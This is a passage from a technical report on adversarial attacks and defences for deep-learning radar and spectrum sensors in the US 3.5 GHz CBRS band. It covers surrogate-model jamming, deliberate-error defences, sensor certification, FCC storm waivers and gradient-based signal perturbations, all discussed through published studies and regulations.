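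In a companion study without an incumbent, *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (Costa and Sagduyu, 2024), a second node sends meaningless signals while the real transmitter is silent, and the jammer wastes power on them. The average peak age, the age just before a new update arrives, fell by more than 8%, and by more than 11% when real messages filled only a fifth of the slots. The model assumes that the jammer receives the decoy twice as strongly as the real transmitter. In a shared band, the decoy signals could also disturb the incumbent.

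### A radar does not come and go by the slot

The 2021 simulation treats each instance as either idle or busy, and the base station acts on each decision separately. A ship's radar doesn't fit this pattern well. *Distinction Between Radar Declaration and Pulse Burst Detection* (Sanders, 2017), a memorandum from the US agency that manages federal spectrum, describes a simple shipborne radar whose antenna turns once every 3.9 seconds. On each turn, its beam sweeps across a fixed receiver and delivers about 19 pulses. Baduwal and Paudel give a rate of 100 to 1,000 pulses per second for radars in the band, so each sweep across the receiver lasts at most about a fifth of a second.

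For the rest of the turn, the sensor may receive very little, but the radar is still sending pulses in other directions and picking up their echoes. A base station that treated those gaps as idle slots could interfere with the radar on every turn.

Sanders therefore separates detecting a burst of pulses from declaring that a radar is present, which may require several bursts. The SAS acts only after a declaration. The declaration applies to a *dynamic protection area*, a zone the SAS must keep free of harmful interference while a radar there is using the band.

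This makes the classifier's 5.6% misdetection rate less worrying than it looks. An ESC has 60 seconds to reach 99% detection, and Sanders's example radar sweeps past about 15 times in that period. If each sweep had a 5.6% chance of being missed, independently of the others, and one detected burst were enough for a declaration, the chance of missing two in a row would be 0.056², or 0.3%, so two sweeps would meet the target. In practice, whatever hides one burst, such as heavy interference, might well hide the next.

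The declaration step can also protect against false alarms, because an ESC that waits for several bursts wouldn't act on a single false one.

### What the attacker could learn in CBRS

The surrogate depends on a close link between the sensor's decisions and the ACKs that follow, but in CBRS, ACKs can continue after the sensor has detected a radar. Within the 300 seconds allowed for clearing a channel, the rules in eCFR give a base station 60 seconds to obey an instruction from the SAS and a phone 10 seconds to obey its base station.

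The attacker in the simulation needed 1,000 labelled samples. If each sample came from a separate ESC decision that took the full 300 seconds to carry out, collecting them would take about three and a half days. Radars would also have to come and go often enough to provide that many decisions.

The attacker's readings would also be less useful. Baduwal and Paudel note that many ESC sensors face the ocean. An attacker inland wouldn't receive the same signals as those sensors. The sensors are also protected from CBRS traffic. *CBRS Incumbent Protections and Encumbrances Overview* (Clegg, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) reports that an SAS must consider the effect on a sensor of lower-power base stations within 40 km and higher-power ones within 80 km. In the simulation, by contrast, the sensor may be in the base station.

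In some places, an attacker has no sensor decision to target. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the band's commercial users, describes these exceptions in *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024). At military test and training ranges, and in some coastal areas, the armed forces reserve frequencies through an online calendar, and the SAS follows the reservations. Eleven ground-based radar sites are always protected.

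But where activation does depend on sensors, a false declaration could affect far more than the one base station in the simulation. Clegg and colleagues write that when a protection area becomes active, the SAS may have to consider lower-power base stations up to 150 km away and, for some areas, higher-power ones more than 450 km away. According to NIST slides, 52% of the US population lives in coastal watershed counties.

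The 100% loss of throughput and the surrogate's near-perfect predictions therefore can't be carried over to CBRS. The more basic finding, that an outsider can try to influence a sensor's decision over the air, still applies. The energy argument also applies in a looser form, since a brief transmission could have effects that far outlast it, but the nine-to-one ratio has no counterpart in the real band.

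Whether such a transmission would work depends on the detector. The 2021 classifier, like the 2019 one, uses only power measurements, but newer detectors examine the waveform. *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* (2025) describes one that is trained on raw signal samples and detects radar 99% of the time at an SINR as low as −5 dB, where interference and noise together are about three times as strong as the radar. It also identifies the type of radar waveform. A detector that can detect radar pulses beneath heavy 5G traffic should be harder to fool with a plain burst of power, but good performance in ordinary interference doesn't guarantee resistance to a signal designed to fool it.

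### Newer designs that resemble the model

Some recent proposals would bring real systems closer to the 2021 simulation by moving the sensing into base stations. *BatStation* (2025) does this for radar, aiming to remove the need for dedicated sensors and let a base station adjust its 5G scheduling immediately. Radar pulses would appear in the same recording as transmissions from the phones it serves, so the design separates the two before looking for radar.

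*Data-Driven Spectrum Access Technologies for 6G* (Sohrabi, Viswanathan and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs, 2026) proposes that 6G networks share frequencies between 7.125 and 8.4 GHz with satellites. Selected base stations would keep a small part of each transmission frame free of phone signals and use it to listen for satellites. Once the stations in an area confirmed a satellite signal, all the stations within the satellite's beam would stop using those frequencies until the signal ended. The reserved part of the frame serves the same purpose as the sensing period in the slot model.

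They consider a simple energy detector for the listening, because it needs no prior knowledge of the satellite's signal. Its weakness is that nobody knows the noise level exactly. Suppose the true level is between *N*/α and α*N*, where *N* is the estimate and α is slightly above 1. To avoid false alarms, the detector's threshold must be above the highest possible noise, α*N*. If the noise is really at its lowest, *N*/α, the satellite signal has to make up the difference, so its power must be at least α² − 1 times the true noise power. With α = 1.1, that is 21%, and the detector can't reliably find a weaker signal however long it listens.

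Deliberate interference in the reserved part of the frame would make this problem worse, though Sohrabi and colleagues don't study attacks. If the threshold stayed the same, the network could detect satellites that weren't there and give up usable spectrum. Raising the threshold would prevent those false alarms but make the network more likely to miss real satellites.

The design has two features that the 2021 model lacks. Several base stations must confirm a signal, so fooling one might not be enough. The network would also use a neural network to forecast its own traffic and schedule sensing for quiet moments, which could make the sensing less regular and harder for an outsider to predict. In a test on 2,250 seconds of recorded traffic, the forecast was within 10 percentage points of the actual load 80% of the time. Sohrabi and colleagues leave open how accurate the sensing can be and how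 quickly a network could react when an incumbent starts to transmit.

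## Deliberate wrong decisions as a defence

A sensing schedule that outsiders can't predict would make an attacker's surrogate model less accurate. In 2019, Sagduyu and colleagues proposed a more direct defence, in which the transmitter deliberately makes some wrong decisions, staying silent in slots it classifies as idle and transmitting in slots it classifies as busy. Because the attacker takes its labels from ACKs, these decisions can poison the attacker's training data.

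Defences such as randomised smoothing, distillation and adversarial training are meant to make the target's classifier harder to fool. Deliberate errors leave the classifier unchanged and are meant to make the attacker's surrogate model less accurate. The group also considered adding randomness to the classifier's weights, which can help when an attacker sees a network's outputs. But a radio attacker sees only transmissions and ACKs, which a small change in the weights may not alter.

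### Which decisions to alter

The classifier gives each sample *s* a score *p(s)* between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold τ. A score below τ means "idle" and any other score means "busy". The further the score is from τ, the more confident the classifier is.

The transmitter alters only confident decisions. It sets the share *P*d of decisions that it may change. It picks a lower cut-off, τ0, so that this share of the "idle" slots score below it, and an upper cut-off, τ1, so that the same share of the "busy" slots score above it. With *P*d at 20%, 100 "idle" slots and 400 "busy" ones, the candidates are the 20 lowest scores and the 80 highest. The transmitter reverses each candidate decision with some probability, so the attacker can't learn a fixed rule for the reversals.

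A wrong label misleads the attacker little near the threshold, because noise and fading already make the outcome hard to predict there. The transmitter's behaviour is most predictable far from the threshold, so a missing ACK after a very quiet reading contradicts the pattern that is most important for the surrogate to learn.

Most of the attacker's false labels must come from idle slots that the transmitter skips, because skipping one changes its label from "ACK" to "no ACK". A transmission into a busy slot usually fails, so the label stays "no ACK", as it would if the transmitter had waited.

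### Results under the evasion attack

Sagduyu and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker that sent bursts in the sensing period and trained its surrogate on the altered behaviour. The last two columns of the table below were calculated for this report from the published percentages and the 96 idle slots.

| Altered decisions | Successes the surrogate missed | Normalised throughput | Success ratio | Transmissions in 500 slots | Successful / failed |
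|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.21% | 3.13% | 75.00% | 4 | 3 / 1 |
| 10% | 10.59% | 15.63% | 15.31% | 98 | 15 / 83 |
| 20% | 35.29% | 41.67% | 28.78% | 139 | 40 / 99 |
| 40% | 42.67% | 51.04% | 18.22% | 269 | 49 / 220 |
| 60% | 69.44% | 76.04% | 18.07% | 404 | 73 / 331 |
| 80% | 93.22% | 56.25% | 13.30% | 406 | 54 / 352 |

The paper's table appears to have the headings for the surrogate's two error rates swapped. The first row contradicts the text, and the later rows also make more sense with the headings switched. At the 60% setting, for example, 69.44% is 50 out of 72 and 17.06% is 73 out of 428. These two groups add up to the 500 test slots, and the smaller one must be the slots with an ACK.

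The attacker gathers its samples before it sends any bursts, so these counts also give a rough idea of how many successes the defence loses when nobody is attacking. At the 60% setting, the transmitter apparently had 72 successes in 500 slots without an attack and 73 with one. The attack did no further damage, but the defence had already reduced successes by about a quarter from the 95 that an undefended transmitter achieves. At 80%, the surrogate missed nearly every success, and the transmitter's own errors caused most of the loss.

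### What the incumbent pays

Part of the recovery would happen even if the attacker's surrogate were perfect. When the transmitter deliberately sends in some of the slots that look busy, some of those will by chance be idle slots that the attack has made look busy.

A transmitter that ignored its sensor and sent in every slot would be immune to bursts in the sensing period. It would succeed in about 95 of 500 slots, for a normalised throughput of 98.96% and a success ratio of 19%. No setting of the defence matches that throughput, and only the 20% setting has a better success ratio. The attacker could jam data instead, which would leave about 40 successes under the earlier energy budget, but it could do the same to a defended transmitter.

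At the 60% setting, the defence offers the incumbent little protection compared with sending blindly. Transmissions in idle slots hardly ever fail in this simulation, so nearly all of the 331 failures must have been collisions with the incumbent, which was active in 404 slots. Without the defence, the attacked transmitter collided with the incumbent once. Even the 10% setting produced 83 failures and 15 successes. The evasion attack harms only the newcomer, but the defence shifts much of the harm to the incumbent, which the sharing rules protect.

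The figure of 404 transmissions doesn't quite fit the stated setting. Altering 60% of 500 decisions changes 300 of them, and the transmitter normally sends in 98 slots, so the total should be at most 398 even if every change added a transmission. The exact number of collisions is therefore uncertain, though a small correction wouldn't change the conclusion. The rule for choosing slots may also add to the harm, because the most confident "busy" scores probably come from slots where the incumbent's signal is strong.

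For a radar, such collisions could mean missed targets. *Effects of RF Interference on Radar Receivers* (Sanders, 2006) reports that air traffic control, weather and maritime radars lost targets in tests when communication-type interference was on for more than about 1–3% of the time. If data fills nine tenths of a slot, the newcomer would transmit for about 18% of the incumbent's active time at the 10% setting and about 74% at the 60% setting. Whether a radar would lose targets also depends on how strong the newcomer's signal is when it reaches the radar.

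CBRS rules do not permit this half of the defence, in which a base station deliberately stays on a channel after an order to leave. According to the federal text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the SAS may authorise higher-power base stations only in line with an approved ESC's information on federal signals.

### Finding the right share

The best share of altered decisions depends on the attacker, which the transmitter can't see. Erpek and colleagues tried the same defence in 2018 against their learned jammer. Throughput was 0.766 packets per slot without a jammer and 0.050 with one. Altering 10% of decisions raised it to 0.132 and altering 20% raised it to 0.216, but at 50% it fell to 0.170. The incumbent was active in about a fifth of the slots, so the 20% setting would have made the transmitter send during incumbent activity in roughly 20 of every 500 slots.

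The transmitter finds this setting by trial and error. It tries 0%, 10%, 20% and so on for 500 slots each, counts the ACKs, and then tests values on either side of the best one. In the simulation, 15% gave 0.182 packets per slot and 25% gave 0.202, so the transmitter stayed at 20%. The search takes about ten rounds, or 5,000 slots.

The search measures only the newcomer's throughput, so it would favour the 60% setting in the 2019 simulation regardless of the harm to the incumbent. It also settles on 0% when nobody is attacking, which Sagduyu and colleagues present as an advantage. But an attacker who is still collecting samples only listens and doesn't reduce throughput, so the defence would be off while the surrogate learned from correct labels. Erpek and colleagues note that their jammer no longer needs ACKs once it has trained its classifier, so switching the defence on later would mislead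 only an attacker who retrains.

An attacker can also jam without a surrogate. In the 2018 study, altering 20% of decisions reduced the transmitter's throughput from 0.140 to 0.120 against the threshold jammer and from 0.383 to 0.306 against the random one. At that setting, an attacker who could switch from the learned jammer to the threshold one would hold throughput to 0.120 instead of 0.216. The defence would still improve on 0.050, but most of the published gain would be lost.

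*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a system for models offered online that gives wrong answers only to queries unlike the model's normal input. A transmitter can't target its deliberate errors this way, because the attacker only listens and sends no queries. The errors therefore affect the transmitter's own link and the incumbent as well as the attacker.

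### False and withheld acknowledgements

Sagduyu and colleagues recognised in 2019 that deliberate transmissions could interfere with other users. They suggested that the receiver create the misleading labels instead, by withholding an ACK after data arrives or sending one when no data has arrived. The transmitter uses a one-bit flag to instruct the receiver.

If the transmitter picks an idle slot for a false label, it sends its data as usual with the flag set. The receiver accepts the data but sends no ACK, so the attacker records a failure even though the slot was used. If the transmitter picks a busy slot, it sends only the flag, and the receiver replies with an ACK if the flag gets through. In every other slot, an ACK has its normal meaning.

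The group expected this version to mislead the attacker just as well and allow more throughput, but reported no separate test of it. It would shorten transmissions in busy slots but not eliminate them, because the flag and the false ACK are still sent while the incumbent is active. The transmitter would also need later confirmation that its unacknowledged data had arrived. An attacker could ignore ACKs and label each slot by whether it detected a data transmission, which the receiver can't hide by withholding an ACK.

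*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021) tested another form of misleading feedback in simulation. The simulated base station learns by trial and error how to assign resource blocks, small portions of the band, to requests from phones. The attacker jams some blocks and listens on them for NACKs, messages reporting failed reception. To mislead the attacker, a phone sends its NACK on a block that isn't jammed, where the attacker isn't listening. If all the phone's blocks are jammed, the phone sends several NACKs so that the attacker overestimates its success.

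The study combined deliberate wrong decisions with two other measures. The base station chose at random among assignments expected to earn at least half the best reward, and it stopped updating what it had learned when its average reward fell by 10%. With five blocks in the band and an attacker able to jam two at once, the three measures together cut the total reward lost after the jamming ended from 418 to 321. When the attacker could jam only one, the loss rose slightly, from 253 to 267.

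A milder version of this defence chooses randomly only among assignments that look equally good, so ideally it does not reduce performance. This is not possible in spectrum sensing, because each slot is either idle or busy.

A second radio can also deceive the jammer, as in the decoy simulation by Costa and Sagduyu, where the real transmitter makes no deliberate errors. Sending a decoy whenever the transmitter was silent reduced the jammer's power by about 4%, and by more than 7% when real messages were less frequent. Costa and Sagduyu suggest randomising the decoy signals or making them imitate the real ones if the jammer learns to recognise decoys.

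### The test on 5G device authentication

The imitation technique began as an attack. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, split a generative adversarial network between two cooperating radios and trained it until its signals reproduced the waveform, the channel effects and the quirks of the radio hardware. These signals fooled a classifier more often than random or replayed ones did.

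In their 2021 paper, Sagduyu and colleagues tested deliberate errors once, against this attack. A base station classifies incoming signals to decide whether they come from a phone entitled to a particular service. The generated signals passed this check 90% of the time when the genuine signal was about twice as strong as the noise (3 dB above it), 66.6% when the two were equal, and 60.6% when the genuine signal was 3 dB below the noise.

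To mislead the attacker, the base station refuses a few genuine phones, those whose signals its classifier recognises with the most confidence. A refused phone can try again. Altering 1% of decisions lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 68.2%, and altering 5% lowered it to 59.4%. Altering 10% or 20% brought no further improvement, with success rates of 62.0% and 61.0%.

The paper gives the signal strength in this test as −3 dB, but the minus sign is probably a misprint. The attack's starting success rate of 90% matches the paper's result for 3 dB, whereas at −3 dB the attack succeeds only 60.6% of the time without a defence. The defended results settle at about that level, so about three in five spoofed signals still got through.

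Sagduyu and colleagues propose a similar defence for spectrum sharing, in which the base station deliberately makes a small number of wrong transmit decisions, but they didn't test it. The authentication result is only weak evidence that it would work, because making 1% of decisions wrong made a large difference to spoofing, while altering 10% of sensing decisions in the 2019 study raised throughput only to 15.63%.

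The base station also makes deliberate errors in only one direction, unlike the transmitter in spectrum sharing. It turns away some genuine phones but never deliberately admits a false one, so the main effect is that some phones have to repeat their request. A spectrum-sharing transmitter could do the same by skipping some idle slots and never deliberately transmitting in a busy one. This would avoid deliberate interference with the incumbent and keep most of the labels that mislead the attacker, but it would lose the transmissions that succeed by luck in attacked slots. Neither paper reports testing this one-sided version.

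### True but ambiguous information

Random errors can also average out. If a transmitter skips one in five of its clearly idle slots, the other four still tend to end in an ACK, and a surrogate with enough samples could learn that "ACK" is the more likely label. The 2018 and 2019 results don't show how many samples that would take.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) later showed how quickly randomness can fail in a related problem, in *Privacy-Preserving Spectrum Data Obfuscation in Next-Generation Spectrum Coexistence Systems*. An incumbent must tell newcomers which frequencies to avoid but wants to hide exactly which one it is using, so it announces a set of several bands that always includes the true one. Here the newcomer is the one trying to learn a pattern.

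Suppose there are ten bands, and each announcement lists the incumbent's true band and three false ones chosen at random. Each false band then has a one-in-three chance of appearing in any announcement. If the incumbent stays on the same band for five announcements, a given false band has a (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, chance of appearing in all five. There are nine false bands, so the chance that any of them appears every time is below 4%. The newcomer can therefore usually find the true band by looking for the one that appears in every announcement.

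In the simulations, the incumbent changed bands with a probability of only 0.3–1% per step, so the newcomer had plenty of time to do this. The newcomer updated its probability for each band after every announcement, while also learning how the incumbent tended to move. It identified the true band much more often than guessing would. When the incumbent instead followed a repeating 100-step pattern, the newcomer recovered the pattern almost perfectly by comparing the same point in successive cycles.

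The incumbent did better by choosing its false bands carefully. One method makes each set overlap as much as possible with the previous one, so an incumbent that hasn't moved can keep announcing the same four bands. In a stronger method, the incumbent runs its own copy of the newcomer's inference and includes the wrong bands that the inference currently rates most plausible. For the repeating pattern, the incumbent adds the same decoy band at the same point in each cycle. These methods substantially reduced the newcomer's accuracy across 300 simulated runs.

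These announcements do not lead a newcomer to interfere as long as it avoids every band in the set, whereas a deliberate transmission in a busy slot causes interference. But when four bands are announced at a time, the newcomer must also leave three unused bands empty.

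## How the US 3.5 GHz band behaves when its radar sensors fail

A transmitter that deliberately ignores a "busy" reading shifts the harm from an attack onto the incumbent. The CBRS rules instead shift it onto commercial users, who must give way whenever a sensor can't tell whether a radar is active. This protects the navy, but it also means that an attacker may be able to disrupt commercial service just by stopping a sensor from working properly, without having to fool it.

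### Sensors and protection areas

Under the rules in the eCFR, the band starts at 3550 MHz, not 3450 MHz as Baduwal and Paudel say. They report that the coastal sensors usually monitor only the lower 100 MHz, from 3550 to 3650 MHz, where most of the radar activity is.

The 2015 rules began with fixed exclusion zones along the coast and around certain radar sites, which were to remain until the FCC approved sensors that could replace them. In May 2018 the FCC allowed SAS operators to use dynamic protection areas instead. Such an area stays inactive, and base stations near it operate normally, until a sensor reports a radar. Engineers at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal spectrum, had helped develop the idea, and NTIA's *Dynamic Protection Areas Will Spur Spectrum Sharing* presents it as a way to get more devices into the band sooner.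 Slides from NIST list areas on the Atlantic, Pacific and Gulf coasts, in Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Guam, and at some inland sites.

The eleven ground-based radars with permanent protection are an exception. They operate below 3500 MHz, outside the band, and NTIA accepted always-active protection areas for them, so a failed sensor changes nothing in those areas.

### What a sensor has to detect

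The federal regulations require an ESC to detect radar "accurately" but give no percentage. The target of 99% detection within 60 seconds at −89 dBm per megahertz comes from *Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Carroll and colleagues, 2017), a test procedure NTIA engineers wrote for the FCC's certification process. The sensor must meet this target with background noise at −109 dBm per megahertz, which is 20 dB lower, so the peak of a radar pulse is 100 times as strong as the average noise.

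The tests take place in a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Engineers prefer to feed the test signals into the sensor through a cable, which removes the effects of distance and surroundings. They use five families of radar signal. The first resembles a radar already on navy ships, with pulses of 0.5 to 2.5 microseconds sent at about 1,000 a second in bursts of 15 to 40. The other four represent designs the navy might use in future, including chirps, which are pulses whose frequency sweeps up or down.

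Each burst imitates a rotating radar beam passing over the sensor, and the sensor has five seconds to report it. Engineers send about 100 bursts or more from each family, first without noise and then with it. If a sensor's true detection rate is 99%, the standard error of the measured rate after 100 bursts is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 100), or about one percentage point, which is the precision the procedure requires.

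Sanders and colleagues used random noise as the background instead of real phone signals, because a 4G signal switches on and off irregularly and has no stable average power, so two laboratories couldn't be sure of running the same test. Noise is a reasonable substitute for many distant base stations but a poor one for an attacker, who could send something shaped like a radar pulse or transmit at a much higher level. The SAS can limit how much its own base stations add to the noise near a sensor, but it can't control an unauthorised transmitter.

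None of the procedure's five key performance indicators limits false alarms, and Baduwal and Paudel note that the FCC sets no strict limit either. A sensor that always reported radar would do very well on detection. The pressure to limit false alarms is commercial, since each one takes spectrum from paying customers. According to the survey, operators often set cautious thresholds and wait for several sensors to agree, although combining reports creates new opportunities for attack.

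Certification also reveals little about how the deployed sensors work. Sanders and colleagues test what a sensor reports, whatever its design. Some sensors detect radar themselves, while others send raw signals to a central computer for detection. Neither the public rules nor the test procedure indicates whether any sensor on the coast uses a neural network, the kind of detector targeted in the simulated ESC attack.

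### Neural radar detectors in research

In published research, neural detectors now work in much heavier interference than the official test includes. *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* compared a network that reads raw signal samples with one that reads spectrograms, which are images of how a signal's power at each frequency changes over time. At an SINR of −5 dB, the spectrogram network was right 99.5% of the time. The raw-sample network was right 96.5% of the time and missed almost 9% of the radar signals.

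The researchers also transmitted radar and 5G signals between small radios placed 1 to 8 feet apart in a laboratory. The spectrogram version again scored 99.5%, while the raw-sample version fell to 91.1%. Producing and reading a spectrogram takes 113 milliseconds, three times as long as the raw-sample method but well within the 60 seconds allowed. SenseORAN, the best earlier detector in the paper's comparison, needed an SINR of at least 12 dB, or a radar signal about 16 times as strong as the interference and noise combined. Compared with the official test's 20 dB, the new detector tolerates about 300 times as much interference for the same radar signal.

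This doesn't mean it would pass the official test. The study's six radar signals are all chirps, and they repeat either 100 to 200 or 20,000 to 30,000 times a second. The official signal families repeat 300 to 3,000 times a second, and the first family is plain pulses, not chirps. The test sets were also small. The study used 1,512 simulated signals at each interference level and held back 10–15% of them for testing, or roughly 150 to 230, so a score of 99.5% means about one mistake.

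The false-alarm figures are harder to interpret. The paper lists zero false positives throughout, but it also gives the spectrogram version a precision of 99.5% at −5 dB, which would mean that about one in 200 of its radar reports was false. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because a detector running continuously, at 113 milliseconds per decision, would make about 765,000 decisions a day. If it misread one idle reading in a thousand, it would produce more than 700 false detections a day, and an operator would need some way to filter them out before they reached the SAS.

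Radars and interference also differ from place to place. Khan, Baduwal and colleagues (2026), in *PERFECT*, simulated sensors at five coastal sites, each with its own mixture of 4G, 5G and two types of radar signal. They generated 22,500 spectrograms and trained a network of about 616,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of one earlier CBRS detector. Networks trained on data from a single site often did badly at others. One trained at the third site found only 59% of what it should have at the fifth.

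Pooling the sensors' recordings might reveal where navy ships go and where the sensors are, so Khan and colleagues used federated learning. Each sensor trains a network on its own recordings and shares only the resulting parameters, which a central server averages and sends back. A small final part of each sensor's network, about 17,000 parameters, stays on that sensor so that it can adapt to local conditions. All five sensors reached about 99% recall with this arrangement.

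That 99% was measured on a narrower task than an ESC has to perform. The network detects radar signals that overlap with a 4G or 5G signal, and a radar with no overlapping traffic falls in its "no harmful overlap" class. An ESC has to report that radar too, so that base stations stay off the frequency. The tests also used an SINR of at least 20 dB, a milder condition than in the 2025 study.

Neither study included an attacker, and both relied mainly on simulated radar. Khan and colleagues explain that security restrictions make it very difficult to record real navy radars at several sites at once. The same restrictions make it hard for outside researchers to check how a detector would behave in a real protection area, with or without deliberate interference.

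### A sensor in doubt counts as a radar

Better detectors would reduce mistakes, but sensors can also lose power, lose their data links or receive too much interference to be useful. If an ESC can't accurately determine whether federal users are active, it must automatically activate the protection area. The FCC restates this duty in *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026), an order issued in September for a hurricane, and traces it to its 2018 order on protection areas.

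| State of the sensor | Radar active | No radar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Base stations give way | Base stations keep operating |
| Unable to tell | Base stations give way | Base stations give way needlessly |
| Wrong without knowing it | Radar suffers interference | Base stations give way needlessly |

Only one of these cases harms the radar, and it is hard for an attacker to cause. The sensor must keep appearing to work while it misses repeated sweeps of the radar's beam. Interference strong enough to mask the pulses might also be strong enough for the operator to notice. The operator would then have to activate the area, which would protect the radar.

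A false "busy" is the easier error to cause, and it can happen in more ways. The sensor can mistake another signal for a radar, or it can lose the ability to tell whether a radar is present. Commercial users have to give way without proof that a ship is there. From the outside, a healthy sensor that finds nothing also looks the same as one that has been misled, so the cautious choice is always to treat the channel as busy.

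A sensor failure may also do more damage than an ordinary radar detection. When a sensor detects radar on one frequency, the SAS can move base stations to another. But if the sensor can't detect radar at all, it can't identify any frequency as clear, so the SAS would presumably have to treat everything the sensor normally monitors as occupied. A Priority Access License gives no protection against this.

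The fail-safe rule works only if the ESC, or the people running it, detect that something is wrong. A dead power supply is easy to detect, but a classifier that confidently returns "idle" because of a well-designed perturbation gives no such warning, and the SAS would go on granting channels. The rule therefore protects the radar much better against crude interference than it would against a successful evasion attack, if anyone could carry one out against a certified sensor.

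### The storm waivers

The best public evidence of the rule's possible effects comes from storms rather than attacks. Federated Wireless, which runs both sensors and an SAS, has repeatedly asked the FCC to waive the rule when bad weather approaches.

In September 2026 Federated feared that Hurricane Lowell would cut the power or data links to sensors covering four protection areas in Hawaii. The areas would then activate whether or not any radar was nearby, and base stations that still had power could go off the air. Federated told the FCC that this could affect about 500 base stations and disconnect thousands of customers, some of whom would need the network to track the storm or restore water and electricity.

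The FCC agreed to let the company treat those areas as inactive while the sensors were cut off. The waiver would end on 18 September, or sooner if power and data links returned. The order cites 18 earlier waivers for severe weather since September 2022.

For Tropical Storm Bertha in July, Federated estimated that about 60,000 base stations near seven protection areas could lose service in an outage, according to the FCC's order for that storm. The company's estimate for Winter Storm Fern in January, also reported by the FCC, was about 25,000 near six of those seven areas. One extra area seems unlikely to explain such a large increase, so these are probably rough figures. The orders don't record how many base stations actually lost service.

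Even so, losing radar sensors can shut down working base stations. Federated, which has to apply the rule, expected this to happen on a large scale if it lost its sensors, and the FCC considered the danger serious enough to suspend part of the radar protection.

Waivers would be harder to use against an attack. They apply only when a power cut or a broken data link stops a sensor from communicating with the SAS. A sensor that was still connected but overwhelmed by interference wouldn't qualify, so its protection area would have to stay active. Operators can also apply before a forecast storm arrives. Federated applied for the Lowell waiver three days before the expected landfall, and the FCC approved it the same day. The Bertha waiver came two days after that storm's expected landfall, even though the storm had been forecast. An attacker would give no warning, and the operator might first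 need time to work out that the cause was an attack.

A waiver also shifts the risk to the radar. While it applies, the SAS treats a disconnected sensor as detecting no radar, so a ship could switch on its radar without the SAS finding out. As a safeguard, the FCC requires Federated to activate an area immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) tells it to, so radar protection during the waiver depends on one of them sending that instruction.

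### Telling the coordinator directly

Messages are already the normal method at test ranges and other sites where the military books frequencies in advance. SAS operators first used a manual portal for these bookings. In August 2023 the FCC directed them to move to the Defense Department's Telecommunications Advanced Research and Dynamic Spectrum Sharing System (TARDyS3), a calendar that passes bookings to the SAS automatically.

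This removes the sensed signal as a target. Interference cannot add or delete a calendar booking, and a surrogate model trained on received power would have no classifier to imitate. The SAS can also receive notice of a radar before it starts transmitting, which a sensor cannot provide.

The rules normally bar an SAS, which a private company runs, from having any link to a military or other sensitive federal system, so the FCC had to waive that ban before any SAS could use TARDyS3. It accepted NTIA's argument that the new portal would be more secure, reliable and resilient than the manual one.

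The remaining risks are those of any online calendar. An intruder with a stolen account could book time that nobody needed and push commercial users off the band, or delete a real booking so that the SAS would let base stations transmit over a radar. Exposing a radar to interference is much harder than clearing the band needlessly when the SAS relies on sensors, but the two might be equally easy with a calendar, unless a nearby sensor could show that the calendar was wrong. The 2023 order doesn't specify what an SAS should do if the portal becomes unreachable, whereas the fail-safe rule covers the equivalent situation for sensors.

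Some errors could happen without an intruder. If staff forget to book, the radar has no protection, and if they book a whole day for an hour-long test, commercial users lose access for the rest of the day. Unlike a sensor, the calendar also lists where and when the military intends to operate, so a leak would reveal those plans in advance.

This is a bigger problem for ships than for test ranges, which stay in one place and are usually publicly known. A booking system for ships would have to tell private companies which stretch of coast a ship was about to reach. The CBRS rules are designed to avoid this. They restrict what an ESC may store about ships' movements and generally don't let it rely on government agencies to report what their radars are doing. The navy can keep its schedule private because the sensors listen for its radars, but they listen on an open channel, where an outsider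 can interfere.

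## Small added signals that mislead signal classifiers

A perturbation that caused a radar sensor to misclassify a signal with high confidence would bypass the CBRS fail-safe rule. Unlike the bursts of plain power sent during the sensing period, such a perturbation can be far weaker than the signal it accompanies, because the attacker shapes it around the classifier's boundaries between signal types.

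Most research on these perturbations concerns classifiers that identify a signal's type. Where Wi-Fi and mobile networks share a band, a receiver may need to detect which of them is transmitting, and a CBRS sensor has to distinguish radar from 4G or 5G. Such a classifier typically takes a short run of I/Q samples, each a pair of numbers, and returns a label.

### The weakest signal that changes the label

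Suppose a transmitter sends a signal *x* while an attacker sends a perturbation *δ*. The receiver gets

*r* = *H*ₜ*x* + *H*ₐ*δ* + *n*

where *H*ₜ is the effect of the channel from the transmitter, *H*ₐ is the effect of the channel from the attacker, and *n* is noise. Each channel weakens a signal and shifts its phase. The two channels usually differ because the transmitter and the attacker are in different places.

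*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) formulates the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the added signal *δ* with the least power, ‖*δ*‖² (the sum of the squares of its values), that makes the classifier return a different label from the one it would return without *δ*. The power also cannot exceed a limit, *P*max, which keeps the attack's energy use low and makes it hard to notice.

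The boundaries inside a neural network are too irregular for an exact solution, so attackers use a shortcut from image research. A network's loss, *L*, measures how badly its output fits the correct label. Close to the received signal, the loss behaves almost like a straight slope:

*L*(*r* + *H*ₐ*δ*) ≈ *L*(*r*) + (*H*ₐ*δ*) · ∇*L*(*r*)

In this formula, *r* is the signal as it would arrive without the attack, and the gradient ∇*L* lists how quickly the loss rises as each input number increases. For a given received power, the loss rises fastest when the perturbation points along the gradient on arrival. An attacker with a copy of the target network can calculate the gradient directly, while any other attacker has to calculate it from a surrogate.

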